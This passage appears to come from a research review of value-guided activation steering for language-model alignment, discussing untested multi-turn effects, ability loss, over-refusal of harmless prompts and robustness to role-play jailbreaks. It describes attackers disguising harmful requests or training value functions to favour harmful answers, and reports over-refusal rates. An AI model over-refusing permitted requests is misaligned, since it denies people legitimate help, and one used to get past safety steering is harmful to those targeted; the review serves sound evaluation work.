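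Ashrafi and colleagues list multi-turn dialogue as untested. Many HH-RLHF prompts contain earlier turns, but the steered model writes only one reply. In a real conversation, each steered reply becomes part of the next prompt, so a mistake can affect later replies. Three of their printed examples show how this might happen. In each, the assistant had already gone along with a harmful request, and RE-Control's reply continued to help while Pref-CTRL's did not. The examples were presumably chosen to illustrate Pref-CTRL's advantage, so they are weak evidence of how often this occurs.

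The closest evidence for reasoning models and agents comes from Kortukov and colleagues, who chose among sentences instead of editing hidden states, and from Luo and colleagues, whose best edits did not follow a value predictor's gradient.

### Side effects on ability and refusals

Steering towards helpful or harmless answers could make a model worse at other tasks. Kong and colleagues, Ashrafi and colleagues, and Karnik and Bansal checked diversity and coherence, but neither measure would reveal arithmetic errors or broken code. The best available result is the rise in truthful answers that Yuan and colleagues measured with RE-Control. A more complete test would run standard maths, coding and knowledge benchmarks with steering on.

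Static steering usually reduces a model's general ability somewhat, and the loss grows with the strength of the steering. *Steer2Edit* (2026) measured refusal rates under attack and average accuracy on maths, programming and common-sense questions for two seven-billion-parameter chat models. Using the steering directions to edit selected components of the models gave higher refusal rates than ordinary steering, with similar or better accuracy. Part of the loss may therefore come from how ordinary steering applies the directions, but nobody has made the same comparison for a value function's gradient.

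A reward for harmlessness could also teach the controller to refuse too often, because refusing is a safe response to almost any question. RE-Control and Pref-CTRL average their win rates over harmful and harmless prompts together, so those rates would not reveal this problem. BRT-Align limits the risk by leaving most answers unchanged, but a filter with the same threshold as its monitor would edit any safe answer that the monitor wrongly flags.

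Successful attacks and refusals of harmless prompts need to be measured together, because a model that refused everything would stop every attack but also refuse every harmless prompt. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) measured both for a method without a value function. On one of its three models, attacks succeeded 12 percent of the time on average, and the model refused 21 percent of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones.

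Steering for helpfulness carries the opposite risk of making the model comply with harmful requests more often. In one static-steering experiment, even steering a model towards happiness, an unrelated quality, reduced its refusals of harmful requests. The test that applied SHP value functions to PKU-SafeRLHF was well suited to checking for this, since SHP rewards helpfulness and PKU-SafeRLHF contains harmful questions. But Ashrafi and colleagues report only win rates, from judges who scored helpfulness, harmlessness and detail together.

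### Adversarial prompts

Most prompts in HarmfulQA and AdvBench are open requests for harmful content. An attacker may instead disguise the request, for example as role-play, so that the model's hidden states resemble those of a harmless conversation. A value function trained on ordinary prompts might then steer the model towards a more detailed answer instead of a refusal.

Results for related methods differ widely. Guan and colleagues found that steering along a probe's direction had almost no effect on a role-play attack that DPO training nearly always stopped. Tran and colleagues had much more success steering with a safety classifier's gradient. Neither team used a value function trained to predict the rewards of finished answers, so RE-Control's robustness to such attacks is unknown. A convincing test would also include attackers who know about the value function and search for prompts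 that it scores wrongly.

People who run a model themselves can switch the steering off. Kong and colleagues warn that they could also train a value function to favour harmful answers. Fine-tuning is harder to remove, although attacks often succeeded against a DPO model that Guan and colleagues had trained further on harmless data.

### Fine-tuning and reranking on unfamiliar prompts

Best-of-N should have an advantage over RE-Control on new prompts because it doesn't need to predict rewards from unfinished answers. But it still depends on the reward model, whose errors hurt performance far more on BigBench-Hard than on GSM8K when Yu and colleagues chose among 512 answers.

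After training, a fine-tuned model needs neither the forecast nor the reward model, but it can still behave badly on prompts unlike those it trained on. The DPO result against role-play attacks is encouraging, but there is no direct comparison of DPO, best-of-N and value-guided steering on unfamiliar prompts. Ashrafi and colleagues ran all three with Hermes3-8B on HH-RLHF. They could have made this comparison without further training by also running those models and the unsteered model on PKU-SafeRLHF and Nectar.
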